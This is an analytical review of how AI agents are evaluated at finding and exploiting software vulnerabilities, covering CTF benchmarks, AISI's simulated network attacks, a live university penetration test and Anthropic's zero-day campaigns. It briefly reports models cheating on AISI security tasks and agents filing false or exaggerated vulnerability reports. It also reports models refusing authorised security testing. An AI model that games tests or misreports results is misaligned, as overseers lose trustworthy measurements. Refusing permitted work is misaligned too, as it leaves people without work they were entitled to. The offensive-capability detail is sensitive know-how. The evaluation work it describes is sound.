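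| Model and budget per task | Repair only | Triggers any flaw | Also repairs it | Repair fixes the catalogued flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4, $10 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, $10 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The main difficulty for agents is finding a flaw. Once they trigger one, they repair it more than 90% of the time. A small share of these repairs pass the automatic checks but only block the failure where it appears, leaving the underlying fault in place.

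More than half of the successful runs dealt with a flaw other than the catalogued one. A grader that accepted only the catalogued flaw would have marked those runs as failures. But accepting any flaw changes what the score means, because an agent can pass by finding an easy flaw in a project whose catalogued flaw is hard.

The budget matters as much here as in the experiments on test setups. At $10 per task, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 28 points. Opus 4.6 costs more per token, and when it can finish its work without the cost limit, it comes within about 3 points of GPT-5.4's $10 score.

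Shi and colleagues also had agents built on Opus 4.5 retry the tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. The success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. The researchers attribute the gain to the feedback, because agents without it mostly repeated their mistakes.

### AISI's expert challenges and "The Last Ones"

AISI sorts its CTF challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

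Even these challenges test skills one at a time. To test whether agents can combine them, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The agent starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack. It has to work through 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI counts the steps completed and the attempts that reach the end.

Small chances of failure at each step compound over a long attack. If an agent had a probability *q* of getting past each step and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps with probability *q*³². At *q* = 0.9 that is about 3%, and *q* would have to be about 0.96 for a 30% chance of finishing. Real agents can retry, so this calculation overstates the difficulty, but it shows how a model can do well on separate challenges and still rarely finish a full attack.

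Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. The best model of 18 months earlier had completed fewer than 2, according to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's tests from March 2026. The summary estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the attack, but AISI now estimates 20, so the human times are rough.

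AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

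Both simulations are easier to attack than a well-run real network. No defenders respond to the attack, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and that the tests can't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Anthropic's figures show that Cybench had reached this point, while CyberGym still had room for higher scores.

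| Model | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 83% |

Mythos Preview was better at security than Opus 4.6, though Cybench results alone would not show it. It scored 16 points higher on CyberGym and averaged six more steps in "The Last Ones", and it found zero-days in real software.

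CyberGym soon began to have the same problem. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8%, Mythos 5 83.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%. With 1,507 tasks and scores near 84%, two equally able models could easily differ by up to about 2.6 points by chance, if their scores vary independently. The 1.8-point gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber is therefore weak evidence that either is better. ExploitGym separates some models that CyberGym barely distinguishes. GPT-5.5 and its specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, are nearly 14 points apart on ExploitGym, compared with about 4 on CyberGym.

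Developers respond by changing the tests. Anthropic included CyberGym in its report on Claude Sonnet 5 at the end of June 2026. In July, it tested Opus 5 on five security benchmarks, including ExploitGym for the first time, but not on Cybench or CyberGym. Changing the tests keeps them informative, but it also means that nobody can use a single benchmark to track progress from one year to the next.

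AISI has tried to keep estimating models' time horizons. Its shorter security tasks include six that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. But AISI can't pin down a model's time horizon unless the model fails some tasks. If it solves tasks of every length, any horizon beyond the longest task fits the results about equally well.

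For that reason, AISI keeps the small token budget and a simple scaffold, although it acknowledges that both understate what models can do. With larger budgets, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

### Contamination

A high score may also reflect contamination, which means that the model's training data included the solutions to the test, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Zhang, Perry and colleagues cite an extreme example from an older set of CTF challenges. Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 final of a university-level competition but got no points in the 2023 final, which took place after the model's training data ended. The later final may also have been harder, and two finals are not much evidence.

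Zhang, Perry and colleagues chose recent competitions for Cybench so that models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. In 2024 this largely worked. Apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data was more recent, the models got nearly all their successes on challenges released after their training data ended. It no longer works, because the competition organisers published detailed solutions and the researchers released their own data and code, and models from 2026 could have trained on all of it.

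Memorization is still unlikely to explain most of the progress. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite CTF competitions, which use new challenges. It finished 25th in one of the year's hardest competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Scores have also risen steeply on AISI's expert challenges, which are private.

To check whether a model has memorised past flaws in public software, researchers can compare its results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ends. In *CyberGym*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.1% of the later ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the earlier flaws and 18.8% on the later ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% and 13.0%. Neither paper finds strong evidence of memorisation.

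The results for the Claude models are reassuring, but those for the OpenAI models are less conclusive. Shi and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.16 for GPT-5.2's fall of 8.7 points, which implies a standard error of about 6 points. The data are compatible with a change between a fall of about 21 points and a gain of about 3, so memory could have helped GPT-5.2 considerably without this test detecting it. The fall might also have occurred because the later flaws are harder.

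Agents can also avoid the intended work during a test. The Decoder reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs on AISI's security tasks.

### What benchmarks do better than open-ended runs

Cybench and CyberGym come with prepared software environments, and a program grades the results, so a second team can run the same tasks and check the score. Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench itself, then gave every result and transcript to the benchmark's makers, who verified them. An open-ended search of live software is harder to repeat, because once developers fix a flaw, nobody can find it again in the current version.

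Fixed tasks also let researchers compare models from different developers and years. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on its shorter tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on its simulated networks. From this it estimated that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from an earlier gap of 6 to 10 months.

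Ho combined about 15 benchmarks into one scale and placed Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test exploit-building, so the estimate applies mainly to that skill.

Benchmarks also have a known number of attempts, and a success is hard to interpret without that number. The companion page on *Cybench* lists 30 trials of each challenge for Opus 4.6 and 10 for Mythos Preview. If a model succeeds in all 30 trials of a challenge, its true success rate on that challenge is above about 90%, with 95% confidence, because 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.90. If it succeeds in 10 out of 10, the lower bound is only about 74%. Opus 4.6's perfect score is therefore better established than that of the newer Mythos Preview.

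The same reasoning applies to "The Last Ones", where three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would occur about 37% of the time. AISI's other results suggest that the newer version is better, but this comparison alone is weak evidence. Readers can calculate this because AISI published the failures along with the successes. They can't do the same for a report of one impressive open-ended run unless the tester also says how many other runs there were.

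## Security tests with a named target and without one

In a security test, researchers can tell an agent which system to attack, what is wrong with that system, and whether an attack has worked. They have withheld different combinations of this information, and how far agents' results fall depends on what is missing.

### One website or a whole domain

Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their ten lab websites, changing only the target. The models ran in Irregular's scaffold, which the company had tuned for CTF challenges. When each run targeted a single site, all three models solved the same nine of the ten challenges.

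The researchers measured cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed runs. If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. Six of the nine challenges cost less than $1 each. The other three cost between $1 and $10, because agents got the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. At about $2 a run, that comes to between $3.30 and $6.70 per flag.

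When the agents got the whole domain instead of one site, they often found several flags in a run but did not find all nine. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as when they got one site.

Wiz and Irregular blame the way the agents spread their effort. The agents jumped between subdomains, checked them superficially and were less likely to follow a promising lead to the end. The human tester concentrated on a site once it looked interesting. The same agents could exploit these flaws when someone sent them to the right site, so they mainly lacked a way of deciding where to work.

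Because the flags stayed in place, the experiment measures only the effect of withholding the target. That effect would probably be larger elsewhere, because this domain held ten sites with planted flaws. An agent exploring it would soon come across one, which is unlikely on a well-maintained company domain. If the agents mostly found the easier flags, the average increase in cost also understates the loss on the harder ones.

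However, a different scaffold might have recovered much of the loss by listing the sites and sending a separate copy of the agent to each, much as Anthropic's scaffold assigned files in its search for unknown flaws. Wiz and Irregular expect that better agent designs could help. They did not publish how many whole-domain runs they did or how many flags were found in them, so readers cannot calculate how much of the difference might be due to chance.

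Naming a target can also narrow a search too much. The one challenge that no agent solved required public information from elsewhere on the internet, but the agents kept attacking the site itself.

Something similar happened when Wiz and Irregular used an agent to investigate a real incident. Wiz's monitoring software had detected unusual activity on a customer's cloud server. The investigators gave the agent a few web directories that an initial scan had found (three in the joint account, about five in Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*). The agent made about 500 tool calls in roughly an hour, mostly trying sophisticated attacks on those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a much wider scan and found the cause, an administration page exposed to the internet, in about five minutes.

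This is one case, and the comparison favours the person, who had watched the agent fail and knew which approach to abandon. The five minutes exclude that watching time. The case is still useful because it shows an agent treating its starting leads as the limits of the search. It did badly with misleading direction, whereas agents in the lab did worse with too little direction.

### What a description of the flaw is worth

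*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) kept the system fixed and varied what the agent knew about the flaw. It used 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report security problems) ranging from $10 to $30,485.

Each flaw is used in three tasks. In *Detect*, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and must find a flaw and write an exploit for it. In *Exploit*, it also gets the full report on one flaw and a program that checks whether an exploit works. In *Patch*, it gets the details of the flaw and must repair it.

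*Detect* is the hardest to grade, because the agent may find any flaw. As in CyberGym, the grader compares versions from before and after a repair, but here it does so for each known flaw. An exploit counts if any of the repairs stops it, or if it does certain kinds of damage, such as making the server unavailable. An exploit of a genuine flaw that is not among the known ones fails if it does none of that damage.

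Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per task. These are the results for six of them:

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
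| Custom agent, o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

No agent succeeded on more than five of the 40 *Detect* tasks, but every agent exploited at least 13 flaws when it had the report. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent $203 on two successful detections and $63 on 27 successful exploits. Each success cost an average of about $101 without the report and $2.34 with it, a ratio of 43.

The ratio is very rough because it is based on only two detections, but it is far above the 2 to 2.5 that Wiz and Irregular measured. Their agents had to pick out vulnerable sites on a domain full of them, while the agents in BountyBench had to find flaws that developers had overlooked in large codebases.

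At one intermediate level, the agent learned the flaw's general class, such as a missing authorisation check, and at the next it also got the title of the bounty report. Knowing the class also helped, raising the combined value of the eight agents' detections from $9,700 to $18,705, or from $5,825 to $8,830 if each bounty counts only once. The totals are noisy, since two of the eight agents earned less with this information than without it.

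An attacker could supply the class by trial and error. Fewer than 1,000 classes exist, and the custom Claude agent cost about $4.50 per task at this level, so trying every class on one system would cost at most about $4,500. The attacker would then have to sort through many reports, most of them presumably wrong.

BountyBench can't show exactly which information made the difference between *Detect* and *Exploit*, because the full report describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and the checking program also gives the agent a success signal. Refusals also affected some scores. Codex refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, while most of the other agents never refused.

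### Ten professionals and several agents on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and a set of AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, under the university's rules for security research. They did not tell either group which machines were vulnerable or what the flaws were. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours.

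The researchers built a scaffold called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts a sub-agent for each promising lead. A separate triage module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran ARTEMIS once with only GPT-5 and once with a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and counted only the first ten hours of each run.

Every valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. Severity points ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Participants got more credit for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming that it existed.

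| Participant | Submitted | Valid | Score | Place among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 (100%) | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 19.4 | 15 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Codex beat two, and CyAgent, the simple agent from *Cybench*, ranked below all ten professionals with either model. Three more scaffolds found nothing, because Claude Code and one security scaffold refused the task and another stalled early.

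ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring. One professional submitted 13 valid findings but placed fourth because they were technically simpler. Ranked by the number of valid findings, ARTEMIS would have come third. The winner had also studied the network before the official start. Lin and colleagues highlight a low cost of $18 an hour, but that is for the GPT-5 version, which placed seventh. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as their $60 figure for a professional.

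The scaffold mattered much more on the live network than on a structured test. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the challenges with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. This contrast supports the argument by Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, that benchmarks such as Cybench lack the depth of real environments.

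ARTEMIS probably did better partly because it could keep working for longer. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS could summarise its progress, clear its memory and continue. That ability would make little difference in a short challenge that ends when the agent finds a flag. But Lin and colleagues ran each combination on the network only once, so luck may have widened the gap.

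They also investigated four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They sent the GPT-5 version back to look for each one, with five levels of hints and up to two hours at each level. When they named only the machine, it found one of the four. With a little general information it found none, with low or medium hints two, and with the strongest hints three. (The paper's text and table disagree about which hints worked for one of the flaws.)

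ARTEMIS made only one attempt at each combination of flaw and hint, so the differences between neighbouring hint levels mean little. But it found every flaw at least once, which shows that it could carry out all four attacks. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was recognising flaws. This agrees with BountyBench, where agents knew which system to examine and still rarely found the flaw. Telling an agent which machine to examine may help much less than describing the machine's flaw.

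The tools also affected the results. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. In another case, ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals' browsers would not open.

The network was real, but the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for this kind of work, which usually takes one or two weeks.

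### False positives when there is no flag

On the university network, nobody told participants whether a finding was genuine before they submitted it. The professionals made 71 submissions, of which 69 (97%) were valid. The agents in the table made 41, of which 27 (66%) were valid. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page.

The 82% for the mixed-model ARTEMIS is imprecise, since nine valid findings out of 11 are compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 98%. It counts only the findings that passed the triage module's filter. Wiz and Irregular also noticed that, without a clear sign of success, their agents reported flaws that did not exist and exaggerated minor ones, though the companies give no figures.

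In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) included false positives in the score. Most of them work for the security company Ethiack, and they released their method as ethibench. The agent gets the address of a web application and a short request to find and exploit all its vulnerabilities, but no source code, flag or indication of how many flaws to expect.

The study used three deliberately vulnerable applications, in which experts had catalogued a total of 108 flaws. One of the applications came from a capture-the-flag (CTF) style benchmark and had a single flag, but the experts listed 20 flaws in it. An agent that got the flag would have had a perfect score on the original benchmark even if it had missed the other 19 flaws.

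Scoring takes two steps. A language model compares each reported finding with every entry in the catalogue and marks all plausible matches. An algorithm then pairs as many findings with entries as it can, using each finding and each entry at most once. A paired finding is a true positive (TP), and a finding with no plausible match is a false positive (FP). If a finding has a plausible match but another finding has already taken that entry, it counts as a duplicate. Catalogue entries left without a finding are false negatives (FN). The two main measures are

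precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

Precision is the share of reports, excluding duplicates, that are correct, and recall is the share of known flaws that the agent found. When Conde and colleagues compared their grader with experts' judgements on 50 findings, the grader made about one mistake on average.

The catalogue may also be incomplete, which is a harder problem because a genuine discovery missing from it counts as a false positive. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review unmatched findings, add the genuine ones to the catalogue and rescore earlier runs. Scoring therefore still needs some human judgement, though less as the catalogue improves.

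The study tested nine combinations of scaffold and model, with three runs on each application. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, with a precision of 81.24%, so nearly one in five of its reports was false. No combination found all the known flaws in a single run.

False positives also change the value of repeated attempts. When there is a flag, a tester can ignore the failures and keep the success, so another attempt can only help. Without a flag, someone has to combine the reports from all the runs. Suppose each run produces eight true findings and two false ones, a precision of 80%. If three runs find the same eight flaws but their false findings are all different, the combined list has eight true findings and six false ones, and precision drops to 57%.

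Conde and colleagues found that combining runs sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a security scaffold called Strix nearly doubled its recall over three runs and stayed fairly precise. Another scaffold, PentAGI, used the same model but accumulated so many false positives that its combined runs scored lower than its average single run on a metric that weights precision more heavily than recall. A formula such as pass@k would not show this difference because it assumes that someone can recognise a success.

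Precision would probably be lower on ordinary software, because these applications contain so many flaws. Suppose a share π of the places that an agent examines are flawed. The agent reports a real flaw with probability *r*, and wrongly reports a flaw in a sound place with probability *f*. Its precision is then

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

An agent that flags 50% of flawed places (*r*) and 5% of sound ones (*f*) has a precision of 81% if 30% of the places are flawed, but 17% if 2% are. Checking each finding separately is therefore much more important in well-maintained software, where flaws are rarer.

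None of these studies ran the same agents on the same targets with and without a flag. They show that agents make many false reports when nothing confirms success, but they don't measure how many of those reports a flag would have prevented.

### Results with 2026 models

Apart from Conde and colleagues' experiment, the studies above used models from 2025, which have since been overtaken by much stronger ones.

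| Test | What the agent got | What it had to find | Confirmation of success | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz and Irregular, whole domain | A domain | The vulnerable sites and their flaws | Flag | September 2025 |
| BountyBench, *Detect* | One system and its code | A flaw | None from the tester | April 2025 |
| ARTEMIS | A network | The vulnerable machines and their flaws | None from the tester | August 2025 |
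| ethibench | One web application | As many flaws as possible | None from the tester | Early 2026 |

EVMbench is the closest counterpart to BountyBench with newer models. It covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It uses about 120 flaws from 40 security audits and has separate tasks for detecting, repairing and exploiting them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), agents do best at exploitation, where they have an explicit goal and can keep trying until the funds are drained. In detection, they sometimes stop after finding one flaw instead of auditing the rest of the code.

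The best agent at detection found 45.6% of the flaws, and the best at exploitation succeeded on 72% of a selected subset. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that hints about a flaw's location raised exploitation from 63% to 96%. The detection rate is far above the 12.5% in BountyBench, but the software and grading differ too much for the comparison to measure progress. The newer models still benefit from being told where to look.

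Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, dispute the conclusion that finding flaws is the main obstacle. They collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts that happened after every model they tested was released, so the models could not have seen them in training. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws. But five agents told to carry out a profitable attack on a copy of the blockchain, without hints, failed in all 110 combinations of agent and incident.

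The detection figure is probably inflated, because the grader does not penalise false reports and an agent can raise its score by listing many suspicions. The attack task was also stricter than the one in EVMbench, since agents had to gather information about the blockchain's state and prepare the funds themselves. Even so, the result limits what one can infer from BountyBench and the ARTEMIS hint trials, because an agent that recognises a flaw may still be unable to exploit it under realistic conditions.

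Wiz has since published a larger benchmark, described in *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, with 257 challenges in five areas, including zero-day discovery. These new tasks do not repeat the whole-domain test, so the 2- to 2.5-fold increase in cost remains a result for 2025 models.

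## Open-ended searches for unknown flaws in real software

In most of the tests above, someone already knew of at least some of the flaws, so the tester had a list to grade against. Anthropic ran two campaigns in 2026 without such a list. It asked its models to find zero-days in widely used open-source programs and treated what they found as evidence of their ability.

### The two campaigns

The first campaign used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them and no scaffold with built-in knowledge of how to find flaws. By the model's release, Anthropic had found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws. Some had gone undetected for decades in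 projects that fuzzers had been testing for years.

The agent had to work out how to search. In one program, it tried fuzzing and then read the code, but found no flaws either way. It then switched to a third approach and found one.

People still made some of the important decisions. They selected the software, as Fortune (2026) noted, and focused on memory errors because these are easy to check. After the search, the model criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and re-ranked the rest. Anthropic's security researchers then checked every flaw and at first wrote the fixes by hand. When there were too many findings for them to handle, they brought in outside researchers.

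According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. In an outside assessment, Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

The second campaign, which Anthropic reported in April, used Mythos Preview with the one-paragraph request, ranked files, parallel runs and checking agent described earlier. Professional reviewers validated the most serious flaws before Anthropic disclosed them to the software's maintainers.

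In one search, Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old, and they also found several dozen other problems. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A similar search of FFmpeg, a library for processing video and audio, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

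The agents in the 1,000 runs started from different files, so the runs weren't repeated attempts at one task. An agent may have had a good chance of finding the old flaw if it started on the right file, but probably had almost none otherwise. Without knowing how many runs started on that file, we can't tell whether the success rate among them was 0.1% or close to 100%.

### How minimal the setup was

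Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tried a setup closer to minimal. It ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, with access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model wandered when given a general request to find vulnerabilities. A single session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of it before the agent's working memory filled up. At that rate, covering the whole repository would take about 1,000 sessions, even if none overlapped.

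Cloudflare therefore built a scaffold that runs about fifty agents at once, each looking for one class of flaw in one part of the code. Another agent, with a different prompt, tries to disprove each finding, and further agents revisit neglected areas, merge duplicates and check whether an attacker could reach each flaw from outside. Cloudflare didn't run a controlled experiment comparing the number of flaws found with and without the scaffold, but its experience fits the result of Wiz and Irregular's whole-domain test, in which agents spread their effort badly when nobody told them where to look.

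Anthropic's file ranking dealt with the same problem more simply. The search was open-ended mainly within each file, where the agent chose its hypotheses, its methods and when to stop. People chose the project and the number of runs, and both people and the scaffold helped filter the findings.

The February campaign may have had more structure than its description suggests. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe it as testing the model's abilities "out of the box", but according to the April account, the April scaffold was the same one Anthropic had used in earlier searches.

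Refusals can also reduce what a search finds. Mythos Preview refused to examine one of Cloudflare's projects until the project's environment changed in an unrelated way. In another case, it confirmed several serious flaws but refused to demonstrate that they were exploitable. A tester who counted such runs as ordinary failures would understate the model's ability.

### Crashes and exploits with a fixed set of attempts

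Anthropic also ran its models on about 1,000 open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz, the collection that CyberGym draws on. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. Anthropic graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5.

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
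|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

The ladder combines features of a benchmark and an open-ended search. Nobody planted the flaws, and the ten tier-5 targets were fully patched. But every model got the same starting points and the same number of runs, so failures can be counted as well as successes. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 in about 0.14% of its runs. The older models never reached it in 7,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the older models' true rate was probably below 0.05%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

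These rates are low partly because each entry point got only one run, whereas an attacker interested in a particular program could make many attempts. A crash in the lower tiers may have little value to an attacker, though, so the 595 shouldn't be read as a count of serious vulnerabilities.

A second experiment tested whether models could build exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Mozilla had since fixed all the flaws. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

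This was a structured task, since the agent started from known flaws and had a clear goal. Many of the 181 successful exploits must have used the same flaws, because Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports from Opus 4.6 in all. The test also ran the engine without the browser's extra defences, including the sandbox, which normally isolates a compromised page from the rest of the computer. The result shows a large improvement in one step of an attack on Firefox, but the same exploits would not necessarily have let the model take over an ordinary user's computer.

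### Comparison with capture-the-flag and other benchmark scores

Benchmarks and real findings both show AI improving at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that the best CyberGym score rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the AI-written reports that maintainers received went from mostly worthless to good.

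They also agree surprisingly well about how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6 at making programs fail. Cybench can't help here, because both models have perfect scores, but on CyberGym the score rose from 67% to 83%. Percentages near the top of a scale are hard to compare with percentages near the bottom, so it helps to convert them to odds. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, its odds of success are

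*p* / (1 − *p*).

On CyberGym, the odds of success rose from about 2.0 for Opus 4.6 to 4.9 for Mythos Preview, a factor of 2.4. In the lowest two tiers of the crash ladder, Opus 4.6 succeeded at about 250 to 275 of 7,000 entry points and Mythos Preview at 595, an increase in the odds by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5. The factors are this close partly by luck, since the tasks differ and the counts are approximate. But in both tests the model mainly has to find an input that makes a program fail, and the description of the flaw, which only CyberGym supplies, seems to have helped the two models to a similar degree.

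Opus 4.6 captured the flag in every Cybench challenge it attempted but almost never built a working exploit for Firefox. A browser engine is much larger than a typical CTF program, and a flaw in it may be exploitable only with great effort or not at all. The next model began to succeed at Firefox exploits, but its CTF score was also perfect, so the score did not reflect the improvement.

CTF scores also leave out false reports, whereas in a search of real software someone has to read and reject each one.

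Anthropic has since returned to structured tests of exploit-building. Its April evaluation relied on searches for new zero-days (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). By May, it was supporting the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which let researchers compare models on the same flaws over time.

### What a zero-day can prove

A model can recall an answer only if it was in the model's training data. If a program's maintainers don't know about a flaw, no public advisory or patch describes it, so a model that finds the flaw must have worked it out. With known flaws, a model may be relying on memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

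This reasoning rules out recall of the particular flaw, but not of similar ones. Programmers repeat one another's mistakes, and Opus 4.6 found some flaws by studying past repairs and searching for places that still needed the same repair. Human researchers do this too, and it is a skill. A model that relies on it may do worse on software unlike anything in its training data, but the campaigns did not test such software separately.

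Researchers also can't tell from a zero-day how many flaws the agent missed. Conde and colleagues could calculate recall because experts had catalogued the flaws in their three applications. Nobody has a complete catalogue for OpenBSD, so several dozen findings could be most of its flaws or a small fraction of them.

Models are harder to compare when the total number of flaws is unknown. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. The later search was at a disadvantage because Mozilla had already fixed the flaws Opus 4.6 found, but it may have had more runs and more staff. Without knowing how much effort went into each search, one can't tell how much of the increase came from the model.

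Anthropic chose programs that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Most of the easy flaws were gone, so finding those that remained is good evidence of skill. Anthropic also focused on memory errors, which made the findings unusually easy to confirm. In the FFmpeg search, Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives by the time they published their results.

We can't assume that record holds for flaws in a program's logic, where the software keeps running and a person has to decide whether its behaviour is wrong. Later Anthropic searches found such flaws, including ways to bypass password checks and access controls. These findings show that the models can find more than memory errors, but not how reliable they are with logic flaws.

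Even for memory errors, the low rate of false positives depends on what testers count. Cloudflare saw consistently more false positives in C and C++ code, where memory errors are most common. The two accounts are compatible because Carlini and colleagues counted findings that a tool had confirmed, whereas Cloudflare tuned its scaffolds to over-report so that it would miss less, then filtered the results.

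Selective reporting is harder to rule out. When Anthropic published the April results, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and describing the rest would have helped attackers. The company therefore described a few examples it considered particularly interesting. For others it published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a document's text. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text hasn't changed since April.

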